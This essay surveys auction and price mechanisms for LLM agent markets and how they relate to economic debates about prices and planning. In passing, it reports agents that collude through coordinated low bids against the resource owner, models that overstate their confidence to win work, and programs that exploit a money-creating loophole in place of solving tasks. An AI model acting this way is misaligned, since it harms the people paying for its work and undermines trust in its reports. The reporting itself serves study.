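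In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro play this game. Each agent ran in a separate session and could not message the others. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round alone ended up at the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise total profit over many rounds changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

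With a further prompt, the agents learned that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and their costs would fall. The prompt also included advice to signal cooperation with a low bid and to punish anyone who took advantage. In one run, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each would bid 0.5 and make a profit of 0.5. One agent then dropped its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, and the first calculated that each could make 0.9 if both bid 0.1. Larger groups approached the best joint outcome when the agents could see one another's bids, but not when they could see only the total.

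Yao and colleagues describe the low bids as cooperation that maximises social welfare, but their measure of welfare leaves out what the owner of the resource receives. To the owner, the low bids are collusion. Two agents that value the resource equally still get equal shares, so nothing is wasted at first. But the price no longer reflects how scarce the resource is. With bids of 0.1 each, a unit is priced at 0.2, although another would be worth 2 to the agents. A company that used this price to decide whether to rent more machines would rent far too few.

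### Paying one's own bid

In a *first-price auction* the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding the item's full value would bring no profit, so bidders *shade* their bids, offering less than the item is worth to them. If two bidders have values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the same maximum, each does best to bid half its value. The item still goes to the one who values it more, so no total value is lost. But when some bidders shade more than others, the item can go to a bidder who values it less, which lowers total value. For example, a service that values a job at 10 and expects weak competition might bid 7 and lose to a service that values it at 8 and bids 7.50.

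Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) asked in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* how large this loss would be if AI agents bid to answer each user's prompt. An agent's value for a prompt is the expected reward for its answer minus the cost of producing that answer. The *price of anarchy* is the lowest possible ratio of the total value at equilibrium to the highest possible total value. Earlier work had shown that this ratio is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, when the bidders' values can follow any pattern, and 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5%, when they are independent.

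Trivedi and colleagues proved that competition raises the 63%. Suppose the second-best bidder always values the prompt at no less than a fraction *α* of the average highest value. The winning bid cannot then fall below that level, and the guarantee becomes:

(1 − 1/*e*) + *α*/*e*

With *α* at one half, this is about 82%. The guarantee is weaker if the rival is only usually that good, though having several such rivals partly makes up for this.

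Losses in their simulations were much smaller than any of these limits allow. They used records of how 110 language models had performed on more than 30,000 prompts, and computed bidding strategies that were approximately in equilibrium. The auctions achieved 99.2% of the best total value. A router that sent each of 20 types of prompt to the model with the best average performance on that type achieved 89.4%, and using the single best model for every prompt achieved 78.1%. The auctions did better because a specialist model could outbid the model that was usually best on prompts where that model was weak.

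Markets with only four models showed the effect of competition. These figures are for equilibria that Trivedi and colleagues chose to be unfavourable:

| Models in the market | How far the winning bid fell below the winner's value | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|
| Four similar general models | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four general models with different strengths | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Two strong general models, two niche models | 22.3% | 0.8% |
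| One strong general model, three niche models | 29.1% | 5.1% |

A strong model with no serious rival can bid far below its true value, and it sometimes bids too low and loses a prompt it should have won. A second strong model largely prevents this. If there isn't one, the platform could enter its own model and openly bid that model's true value, which sets a minimum for the other bidders.

One practical advantage of first-price auctions over second-price auctions is that the winner pays its own bid, so it does not have to trust the auctioneer to report the second-highest bid truthfully. Given losses of 1% to 5%, the case for a complicated rule that guarantees honest bidding looks fairly weak, at least for selling one prompt at a time. But each simulated bidder estimated its value from records of its performance on similar prompts, and the simulation treated that estimate as the true value.

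### Services that misjudge themselves

Even an honest bid can be wrong if the bidder misjudges its own abilities. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested how well six language models could predict their own performance on 93 tasks, each requiring a fix to a reported problem in real open-source software. Before attempting a task, the model estimated its chance of success in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use.

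| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual pass rate | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
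| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models were about equally good at the work, but their confidence varied widely. All of them underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. Only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than predicting the average pass rate for every task.

Fradkin and Krishnan turned these estimates into bids with a formula. A service receives its price *b* only if it succeeds, pays for its tokens either way, and pays a penalty if it fails. If it succeeds with probability *p*, its expected profit is *p* × *b* − token cost − penalty × (1 − *p*). The bid at which it breaks even is therefore:

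*b* = (token cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

With a token cost of $0.10 and a penalty of $2, a service that estimates its chance of success at 80% bids $0.625, and one that estimates 93% bids $0.258. If both really succeed 80% of the time, the overconfident service wins the job, and at a price of $0.40 it would lose $0.18 on average. Underestimating token costs also lowers a service's bid, but by less here. If the first service expected to spend $0.01 on tokens instead of $0.10, its bid would drop to about $0.51.

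In the simulated auctions, each model bid alone against a maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1. If its bid was lower, it won the task and was paid the maximum price. Gemini and GPT-5.2 had the same pass rate, but Gemini won nearly 16 times as often. It also earned the most, at $0.303 per task. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006, although it could have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Underconfidence therefore cost the models more than overconfidence did. But each auction had only one bidder, so Gemini's overconfidence could not take work from a better-suited model.

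A record of past performance made the models' average confidence more accurate but had little effect on their auction profits. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its pass rate, stated confidence and token use on the other tasks. Average confidence across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, against an actual pass rate of 79.0%, and the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 10.7 percentage points to 6.2. Profits went from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. A model could learn from the record how good it was in general, but bidding well depends on knowing which particular tasks it can do. Even with the record, the models' forecasts were slightly less accurate overall than always stating the average pass rate.

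The same six models then competed for work in a live market on 50 of the tasks. A scoring rule combined each model's asking price with its stated chance of success, and if the winner failed, a different model got a second attempt:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market in which models had their past records | 28 |
| A language model assigned the tasks | 27 |
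| GPT-5.2 did every task | 24 |

Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, as large as any other difference in the table, so these results do not show that one arrangement is better than another. The second run went badly mainly because Gemini bid aggressively and won work that other models would have done better. The models' working conditions had a clearer effect. With better tools, including the ability to run tests and revise its work, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the 50 tasks alone. A later experiment, described in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, favoured the market more strongly. Putting a frontier model in charge of other models cost four times as much as letting them compete and produced worse results.

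The six models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Better payment rules cannot close this gap, because they give a service a reason to report what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, proposes to stop agents from inflating their stated confidence to win work by checking a sample of outcomes and charging agents for the opportunities they take from others. Stating its real confidence would then be an agent's best policy, but a service that really is 93% sure and wrong would still report 93%.

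Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that a market should therefore weigh each bid by the bidder's record, including how often its past estimates were right. This seems sensible, but it returns some of the work to a central program, which must keep the records and set how much weight they get.

### Winners that subcontract

The winner of an auction can subcontract part of the job. Suppose a service wins a contract to translate a technical manual and test the code in it, for $5. Testing the code itself would cost it $2, but another service offers to do that part for $1.20. Subcontracting saves the winner $0.80. Neither the client nor the auctioneer has to know how the job divides into parts, but the winner does, and it also has to judge whether the other service is reliable.

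*Markets, not planners* (Liu and co-authors, 2026), which Trivedi and colleagues cite as an example of the VCG approach, applies auctions to teams of language-model agents. A poster by six of its authors, *Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions*, describes a labour market for agents. Agents bid for jobs, and a separate language model for each job picks the winner by weighing the price against the bidder's reputation. The winner splits the job into parts, decides which to do itself, and invites bids for the rest. An agent that completes a task can also publish its method as a "patent" and charge other agents to use it.

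In simulations, this market had a higher success rate than a central planner, and the patents reduced the total cost of the work. The poster attributes the higher success rate to how well prices handle scattered information. That may be part of the reason, but the market also had subcontracting and patents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prices. A planner that could reuse the same methods might also have done better.

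## Can services in a chain pay one another for the steps of a long task?

Services in a chain can pay one another by reselling the work. One service buys it unfinished, improves it and sells it to the next, and the last one sells the finished product to the client. No service has to know which parts the whole job needs, as a contractor does when splitting a job among subcontractors. A service that makes the later steps easier can charge more, so part of the client's payment reaches the services that did the earlier steps.

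### The bucket brigade

The idea comes from machine learning, where a program may take many steps before it earns a reward and then has to work out which of them helped. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, studied programs made of simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a number called its strength. When the conditions of several rules hold at once, each rule bids a fraction of its strength, and the highest bidders act. Each winner pays its bid to the rules whose actions in the previous step made its condition true. When the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment share it.

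Suppose three rules always act in the same order. Each starts with a strength of 8 and bids a quarter of its strength, and the third rule earns a reward of 20 every time:

| | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| After run 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 26.00 |
| After run 2 | 8.00 | 12.50 | 39.50 |
| After run 3 | 9.13 | 19.25 | 49.63 |

The first rule starts to benefit from the reward on the third run. In general, credit takes about *n* repetitions to reach a rule that acts *n* steps before the reward, but no rule needs a record of the whole sequence. The payments also weed out free riders. A rule that falsely signals that it has set up the next step pays its own bid but often receives no payment from another rule, so it gradually loses strength.

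### One owner at a time

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) report that programs of Holland's type never learned to link long chains of rules. They blamed unclear ownership. Because several rules act at once and share the reward, a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm.

*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an artificial economy called the Hayek Machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It auctions the entire problem to one small program at a time. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, takes its actions, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid. An owner can keep the problem by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Under principles taken from Miller and Drexler, everything has an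 owner, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one program pays, another receives. According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, which presents the first version, the price of acting comes to estimate the future reward.

In Baum and Durdanovic's version, the programs start as random code. Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. Every program pays a small tax on the computing it uses, and the system deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

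They tested this economy on a puzzle that required rearranging coloured blocks on three stacks until one stack matched a template. It learned to solve almost all random puzzles with templates 200 blocks high, whereas competing methods managed at most eight. Small changes to the rules made it perform far worse. When the system chose winners at random in proportion to their bids, it never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. When a loophole let programs create money, they learned to exploit it instead of solving puzzles.

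### Exact copies and the right price

These systems worked in some experiments, but nobody had proved that selfish bidding would lead to the best overall plan. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* for a version with second-price auctions and at least two exact copies of every agent. In that version, it is an equilibrium for each agent to bid the most that the whole system could still earn if that agent acted next. The winner's copy makes the same bid, so the price of the unfinished work equals the winning bid, which is the work's value under the best plan.

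For example, suppose a client will pay $10 for a translated manual, and someone owns the notes for it. The work has three steps: drafting, translating and checking. A careful draft costs more than a quick one, but is easier to translate. With two copies of every service, the bids follow from the last step backwards:

| Work for sale | Buyer's next step | Cost of the step | Resale price | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
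| Translated manual | Check it | 1.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| Clean draft | Translate it | 2.00 | 9.00 | 7.00 |
| Rough draft | Translate it | 4.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| Notes | Draft carefully | 2.50 | 7.00 | 4.50 |
| Notes | Draft quickly | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

A careful drafter wins the notes for $4.50, which is also the total value of the best plan ($10 minus the three costs). The quick route would leave only $4. The drafter only needs to know one thing about translation, that clean drafts sell for $2 more.

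The proof works backwards in the same way. At the last step, the agents are in an ordinary second-price auction with a known reward, so honest bidding is best. That determines what the work is worth one step earlier, where the same argument applies.

The copies close the gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Under the plain second-price rule, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. A checker with no rival could bid $100 for the translated manual and pay nothing, and translators would then pay up to $98 for a clean draft, a price unrelated to the client's $10. Copies also give a worse agent that wins by overbidding a reason to lower its bid. Chang and colleagues give a case without copies in which one agent's value is 1 and the other's is 2. If they bid 100 and 0, the worse agent wins and pays nothing, and the better one could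 win only by paying 100, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

In one experiment, agents had to move along a line of six positions to reach a reward of 0.8 at the end. Sellers received only what buyers paid, which was the second-highest bid. Without copies, the bids fell almost to zero and the agents failed to find the best route, whereas adding copies brought the bids close to the true values.

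### Prices as derivatives

When services can vary their output by small amounts, passing prices back along a chain closely resembles how neural networks learn. Suppose one service turns *x* hours of compute into 20√*x* pages of clean text, and another turns every two pages into one database entry. Clients pay $4 per entry, so a page is worth $2. With 4 hours, the first service produces 40 pages, and a little more time would add pages at a rate of 5 per hour. Extra time is therefore worth 5 × $2 = $10 per hour.

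Each service sets the price of its input by multiplying the price of its output by the rate at which extra input becomes extra output. This is the chain rule from calculus, which is also used in *backpropagation*, the standard way to compute the adjustments in training a neural network. Backpropagation works back through the layers from the network's final score to find how much a small change in each earlier quantity would change that score. The price of an hour is the same kind of derivative, and also the shadow price of compute. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, extend this comparison from a single chain to markets with many goods.

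The comparison requires competition. If only one service bought pages, it could offer less than $2, and the price would understate what a page adds to the final value. The market must also be in equilibrium. If hours currently cost $6, the first service will buy more than 4 of them, and the value of what it produces with an extra hour will fall until it matches the price. Until then, the price isn't the derivative of the final value. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version also needs a fixed pattern of who supplies whom, and prices stable enough for each service to predict what its output will sell for. They assume some method finds the equilibrium, though they note computing it is often intractable.

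Derivatives also cover only small changes, so they aren't enough for choosing between a careful draft and a quick one. That choice requires a market price for each kind of draft, as in Chang and colleagues' auctions.

### Too much competition and too little

In the manual example, the translator buys a draft for $7, spends $2 and sells the result for $9, so it makes no profit. The checker and the drafter make none either. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that this gives owners no reason to take part, especially if doing so carries any risk. An owner also wouldn't enter a copy of its own agent, because the copy would compete away its profit, and the owner would try to stop rivals from copying the agent.

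Gemp and colleagues tested the opposite extreme in a simulated translation network. Each agent could translate between one pair of languages, and completing a task earned $1. Going directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With only one agent for each pair, the agent that translated out of Spanish had no competition, and all three payment rules they tried went wrong:

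- In the ordinary second-price auction, it bid about $0.88 and paid nothing. The platform had to supply the $0.88 for the seller.
- When the seller received only what the buyer paid, the seller got nothing.
- In a first-price auction, the sole buyer learned to lower its bid almost to zero.

Under the last two rules, the failure spread. The agent that translated French into Spanish could not cover its costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy removed a bidder from an earlier auction, which could leave that auction with only one buyer too, and the bankruptcies continued until the whole network failed.

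Adding competitors with somewhat different costs fixed this. With two agents per pair, the market worked for two of the four bidding methods that Gemp and colleagues tried, and with four agents it worked for all of them. The winners could make a profit because their nearest rival was slightly less efficient. One of the methods that failed with two agents bid randomly around its estimate of the winning level, so it lost half the auctions even when the estimate was perfect. With only one other bidder, that was enough to break the chain.

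However, profits can distort the plan. Suppose each winner in the manual example has a slightly costlier rival instead of a copy. The rival checker's cost is $1.50, and the rival translator's is $2.80 for a clean draft and $4.20 for a rough one. If each winner bids just enough to beat its rival, a translated manual sells for about $8.50, a clean draft for $5.70 and a rough draft for $4.30. The careful drafter can now pay only $3.20 for the notes, while the quick drafter can pay $3.30, so the quick drafter wins and total value falls from $4.50 to $4. This happens because the better translator keeps $0.80 of the value of a clean draft but only $0.20 of the value of a rough one, so the careful drafter no longer receives the full benefit of its care.

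Trivedi and colleagues expect close rivals to be common, because developers often distil the best models into cheaper ones that perform similarly. Their guarantees apply to single auctions. In a chain, the profit margin taken at each step reduces what the earlier steps receive, so a long task needs close rivals at every step.

### Buying and selling research

Gemp and colleagues then tested first-price chains with language models. The models did not change during training. Because language models often misjudge themselves, as *MarketBench* showed, each agent had a small separate network that learned what the current work was worth and how far below that value to bid.

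The main test was a set of research questions about 1,000 invented corporate and scientific controversies. The facts were spread over four collections: encyclopedia articles, technical papers, news and social media. A question might name a critic on social media, and the agents would have to identify a company from the critic's post, then find a figure in a study of the company's product. Two agents competed to search each collection, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones. Another agent wrote the final answer. The baseline was a single agent that could search all four collections and had the same limit of eight steps.

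| Arrangement | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 3.23 | $0.35 |
| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 4.37 | $10.60 |
| Market of Flash-Lite agents, mirror descent | 73.4% | 3.12 | $1.02 |
| Market of Flash-Lite agents, PPO | 40.0% | 1.85 | $0.53 |

With mirror descent, the better bidding method, the market closed about 82% of the gap between the two single agents at roughly a tenth of the stronger one's cost. Under this method, an agent bids a smaller share of its estimated value after a win and a larger share after a loss. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, compares each profit with the agent's past average. As competition grew, an agent that raised its bid and still lost earned less than its average, so PPO trained it to bid lower when it should have bid higher.

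The gain may not have come from prices alone. A central assessor, another language model, read the question and everything the agents had found, then scored each agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be next. The agents based their bids on these scores. The assessor's instructions required a low score for the answering agent until the necessary facts were in. This is much of an integrator's work, and it accounted for nearly half of the market's cost. The single agents had no such help, and the bidding networks had trained on the same kind of task. The table also lacks an arrangement in which the assessor picks the agent with the highest score, which would have shown how much the bidding added.

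The market was less useful on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. It answered 85.0% correctly, compared with 84.8% for a single agent on the same model and 91.2% for one on the stronger model. The market cost $3.44 per 1,000 questions and the weaker single agent cost $0.42, with the assessor accounting for almost all of the difference. However, each of the market's fact-finders could read only one of the ten paragraphs, a limit the single agent didn't have.

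A test on hard mathematics problems gives better evidence for the bidding itself. Separate agents proposed, checked and revised solutions, and a submitter could bid to hand in the current answer. Work stopped when the submitter outbid the agents bidding to continue. The auction reached 74.8% accuracy with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem, slightly better than the 72.6% reached with 0.24 revisions when a language model read the reviewer's feedback and decided whether to revise. Revising every solution twice reached 71.8%. The auction again relied on an assessor's scores.

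Gemp and colleagues name the central assessor and the need for competition at every step as limitations. Their agents also consider only the next sale, and the work has to be strictly sequential, though real projects often aren't. If a translator and a tester could both start from the same draft, the draft would be worth the sum of what it adds for each, but selling it to one buyer would bring in only part of that. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

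### An economy that replaces its agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) instead handle competition by breeding new competitors. All the agents use the same frozen language model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a condition for when to act, instructions for what to do, a fixed bid and some wealth. At each step, the agents whose conditions are met enter their bids. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent receives the reward for the finished task.

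Agents also pay rent from time to time, and those that run out of money disappear. Some replacements are variations on the richest agents, and others try to correct the failures of bankrupt ones. A new agent bids slightly more than the highest competing bid in its first auction, which guarantees it one trial, and keeps that bid permanently.

Although no agent changes its bid, the surviving bids should approach the value of acting. An agent that bids more than its work brings in eventually goes bankrupt, while one that bids less makes a profit and has offspring that bid slightly more and take over its auctions. These offspring serve roughly the same purpose as Chang and colleagues' copies, but no owner has to volunteer them. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up within a small margin of the true value, provided that similar situations keep recurring and a nearly ideal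 agent always has some chance of appearing. They also note that colluding agents can survive as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money to outsiders.

They tested the system in five domains, with agents that could each do only part of the task. In financial research, for instance, each agent had one of the four tools.

| Domain | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 57.0%, up from 15.9% before training | 51.9%, single agent |
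| Financial research | 60.0%, up from 45.0% | 45.0%, single agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best, self-improving agents |
| Fitting a neural network to a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent |
| Routing data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 673 mean, 657 best | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

The headline figure of 57.0% for mathematics comes from the best run. The mean was 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. In scientific research, the mean covers populations at different stages of training, so it may understate what a fully trained population can do. The best score overstates performance, because picking the highest of several results favors lucky runs. Luck has a large effect on the financial and scientific results, since those tests had only 20 questions each and one question is worth five percentage points.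 It is less of a problem for chips and data routing, where an engineer can run a search several times and keep the best design.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system in the financial test:

| Version | Mean score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variations on successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No new agents based on failures | 26.0% | 40.0% |
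| Single agent with all tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by 4.5 points, less than one question out of 20, while removing the agents that learned from failures lowered it by 26.5 points. Most of the improvement in this test therefore seems to have come from rewriting prompts and keeping the good ones.

The population did not always stay specialised either. In the scientific test, descendants of one agent handled nine of the eleven successful training tasks. That agent originally only worked through derivations, but its prompt gradually expanded to include checks that had been a separate verifier's job. In the financial test, an added agent with all four tools never dominated, and the number of specialists grew.

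### Benefits that come after the last sale

In both systems, payments pass back only within one task, or *episode*, and stop once the last service has its reward. Suppose the careful drafter could spend an extra $1 on a glossary that would save $0.40 on the translation of this manual and of each of the next nine. The glossary would save $4 in all, but this manual's translator would pay only $0.40 more for the draft. The drafter could afford only $3.90 for the notes and would lose the auction to a drafter that made no glossary. In Economy of Minds, a glossary-maker that bid high enough to win would lose money each time and go bankrupt.

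If a customer finds a serious mistake a month after delivery, the checker already has its money. A client could hold back part of the payment until then, but the checker would have to stay in business to collect it.

One remedy is to sell the glossary separately, much as agents could sell their methods as "patents" in the labour market described earlier. This works if a service can own the benefit and later buyers can recognise it. Another is to treat all ten manuals as one long task, so that whoever buys the unfinished series also buys the glossary. The price would then include the future savings, but the services would need experience of whole series to learn that price. Qi and colleagues trained on 100 mathematics problems and 30 financial ones. A company may never have that many comparable ten-manual projects, and in Holland's scheme credit moves back only one step per repetition.

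Holland proposed a shortcut for long plans, in which a general rule, such as one for "going home", stays active from the start of the plan until the reward arrives. The general rule receives a share of the reward. The next time the rule that started the plan acts, the general rule passes it part of that share, however many steps separate the start from the reward. For the manuals, the equivalent would be a service that stays involved in all ten, buys useful early work such as the glossary, and earns its money back at the end. It would have to keep working and keep its wealth long after a service limited to one manual would have stopped.

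## What knowledge cannot be carried by a price?

A glossary for ten manuals is worth making only if somebody learns in time that nine more manuals are coming. Better payment rules can reward a service for acting on that fact, but they cannot provide the fact itself. Economists have argued for about a century over how decision-makers get the facts they need for a good plan, and which of those facts a price can replace.

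### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, distinguished the logic of a plan from the data it needs. Someone with all the relevant facts, a settled set of preferences and full knowledge of the available means has only a mathematical problem left. Economists had already worked out the answer, which is roughly that the last unit of a resource must be worth the same in every use. The best plan in the compute example meets this condition, but that example supplied all three formulas at the start. In a real economy, nobody has all the facts, because separate people hold them in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces.

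Hayek allowed that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although choosing them would be a problem in itself. The main difficulty was that the board would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. One of his examples is the shipper who earns a living by filling empty or half-empty tramp steamers, cargo ships with no fixed route. Knowing which ship has room is as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

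Such facts change too fast for a plan made long in advance. Hayek argued that an industry's total output can look steady from year to year because people adjust every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. Facts are also lost in reporting, because adding up figures for a centre means treating items as identical when they differ in location, quality or some other detail that may be decisive. Economists use the term *knowledge problem* for the argument that the facts needed for a good plan are scattered, changing and often impossible to report to a centre.

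The company's "12 hours of compute" is a total of this kind. Suppose seven of the hours are on old machines with too little memory for forecasting. The plan of 2, 4 and 6 hours then fails, because it gives forecasting six hours and only five are suitable. A central planner who knew only the total would miss this, and so would a price-setter who used a single price for all 12 hours. Two prices solve the problem. At 0.60 for a good hour and 0.43 for an old one, forecasting takes the five good hours, translation takes 2.33 of the old ones, and testing takes the other 4.67. But someone who knew the machines had to notice the difference and list two resources instead of one.

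When the people on the spot make the decisions, those decisions still have to fit together. Hayek used the example of tin to explain how prices help. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, the price rises, and users economise without needing to know which happened, just as the translation service cut its hours without knowing about the contract or the broken machines. Some users switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and then to substitutes for the substitutes. Nobody sees the whole economy, but each person's view overlaps with that of others, so the effects spread. Hayek claimed only that thousands of people move in the right direction, though not perfectly, and less well when prices are rigid.

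### A planning board that sets prices

This contributed to the *socialist calculation debate*, which Ludwig von Mises had opened about 25 years earlier. Otto Neurath had proposed an economy without money, in which planners would count in tons and kilowatts. Mises replied that planners need market prices for machines, land and materials, and that such prices can exist only if those things are privately owned. Without such prices, a planner could not tell whether a ton of steel does more good in a bridge or in a tractor.

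The economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem of comparing values. He agreed that planners must compare them but denied that the values have to come from markets in capital. A central planning board could announce prices and correct them by trial and error, raising the prices of goods that ran short and lowering the prices of goods that piled up. Managers of publicly owned firms would be required to choose output so that marginal cost equaled price. The profits would go to the public as a dividend, much as Wellman's program refunded the carriers' profits to the shippers.

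Lange's board plays the role of the price-setter in dual decomposition, but for a whole country. The reply is mathematically sound under the conditions set out in earlier sections, so a defender of central ownership can use prices too.

But Lange assumed that managers already know their marginal costs, while Hayek thought that finding and reducing those costs was much of the work. With the same equipment, one manager may produce far more cheaply than another, and keeping costs from rising is a constant struggle. The board's prices could settle even if managers failed to keep costs down. Suppose the forecasting service wastes half of every hour, so that its value from *x* hours is 3 ln(*x*/2) instead of 3 ln(*x*). The gain from a little more time is still 3/*x*, so it asks for the same hours as before at any given price. The search still ends at 0.5 and 6 hours, and the company is 2.08 worse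 off, but the loss doesn't show in the prices or the hours.

Hayek made a related objection to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's claim that consumers who value final goods thereby also value the means of producing them. Hayek argued that the second value follows from the first only for somebody who also knows the conditions of supply. In the manual example, the client's $10 makes a clean draft worth $7 only because translating it costs $2 and checking the translation costs $1. The client knew neither cost, and the bidding determined the $7 value.

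### Solving the plan faster

Some later writers, including Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, have argued that modern computers are fast enough to plan an economy in physical units, without prices. A recent mathematical result supports their argument. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for *linear programming*, the problem of finding the best plan when value and resource use are both proportional to the amounts chosen. "Strongly polynomial" means the number of arithmetic steps grows only moderately with the size of the problem and does not depend on how many digits the figures have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

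The algorithm finds the best plan for the figures somebody gives it. In the linear example from the discussion of Dantzig and Wolfe's method, the best plan gives testing 8 hours worth 3 each and translation 4 hours worth 2 each, for a total of 32. Suppose some of the software arrives broken tonight, so testing can use only 5 hours. If nobody reports this, the solver returns the same plan, three hours go unused and the total falls to 23. With the correct figure, it would have given translation 7 hours, for a total of 29. A faster solver would return the same wrong plan sooner, although it would also let a planner revise the plan more often when corrections do arrive.

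A standard theorem states that prices can support any efficient plan in a suitable economy. In *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, Segal (2006) concludes that constructing those prices takes all the information about the economy, and anyone who has that information can compute the plan and impose it directly, without using prices. Some methods for linear programming never compute prices. Faster algorithms therefore strengthen the case for an integrator where the data are already in one place, as they would be if the company kept its three value formulas in a shared folder. They make much less difference where the data are spread among different parties.

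### How many numbers a good plan takes

Economists later turned the intuition about tin into theorems by counting messages. They started with the task of proving that a proposed plan is the best, which is easier than finding the best plan. In this task, someone who knows everything announces a plan and a few numbers to an audience that knows nothing. Each party accepts or rejects the announcement using only its own information, and if all accept, the audience can be sure that the plan is the best.

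In the compute example, the announcement is a price of 0.5 and amounts of 2, 4 and 6 hours. Each service accepts because its amount is its best choice at that price, and the amounts add up to 12. This proves that the plan is efficient without any service revealing its formula. Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter showed that in convex economies, those with diminishing returns and convex limits, no other mechanism in a broad class can verify an efficient plan with fewer numbers than a price mechanism. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) summarises this result.

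The theorem covers only mechanisms in which a tiny error in the message cannot completely change its meaning. This excludes mechanisms that pack two numbers into one. For example, alternating the digits of 0.10 and 0.00 gives 0.1000, but 0.0999, which is almost the same number, unpacks into 0.09 and 0.99.

Counting bits instead of numbers shows that an ordinary auction is not always the shortest procedure. Segal takes one object and two agents, each of whom values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3:

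| Procedure | Bits sent |
|---|---|
| Both agents report their values | 4 |
| One agent reports its value and the other decides who gets the object | 3 |
| The price rises step by step until an agent drops out | 1 to 3 |
| One agent reports "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3) and the other decides | 2 |

In the last procedure, the second agent takes the object after "low" unless its own value is 0, and after "high" only if its own value is 3. The object always goes to an agent with the highest value. Although the agents never state a price, each of the four possible endings implies one. For example, if the report is "low" and the second agent takes the object, the first agent's value is at most 1 and the second's is at least 1, so a price of 1 would have led to the same result. The other endings imply prices of 0, 2 and 3.

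Nisan and Segal proved that, for any set of private values, communication that finds the plan with the highest total value must also reveal prices that support it, even if everybody is honest. But the prices may have to differ between buyers, and there may have to be one for every combination of items. With *L* items there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> − 1 combinations. In the worst case, finding the best plan takes as much communication as a full report of one agent's values.

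The number of combinations was already a problem for the VCG auction, but this result is stronger because it shows that no procedure can avoid the problem in general. Even an approximate procedure needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items if it must guarantee a better result than selling them all to one buyer as a single lot.

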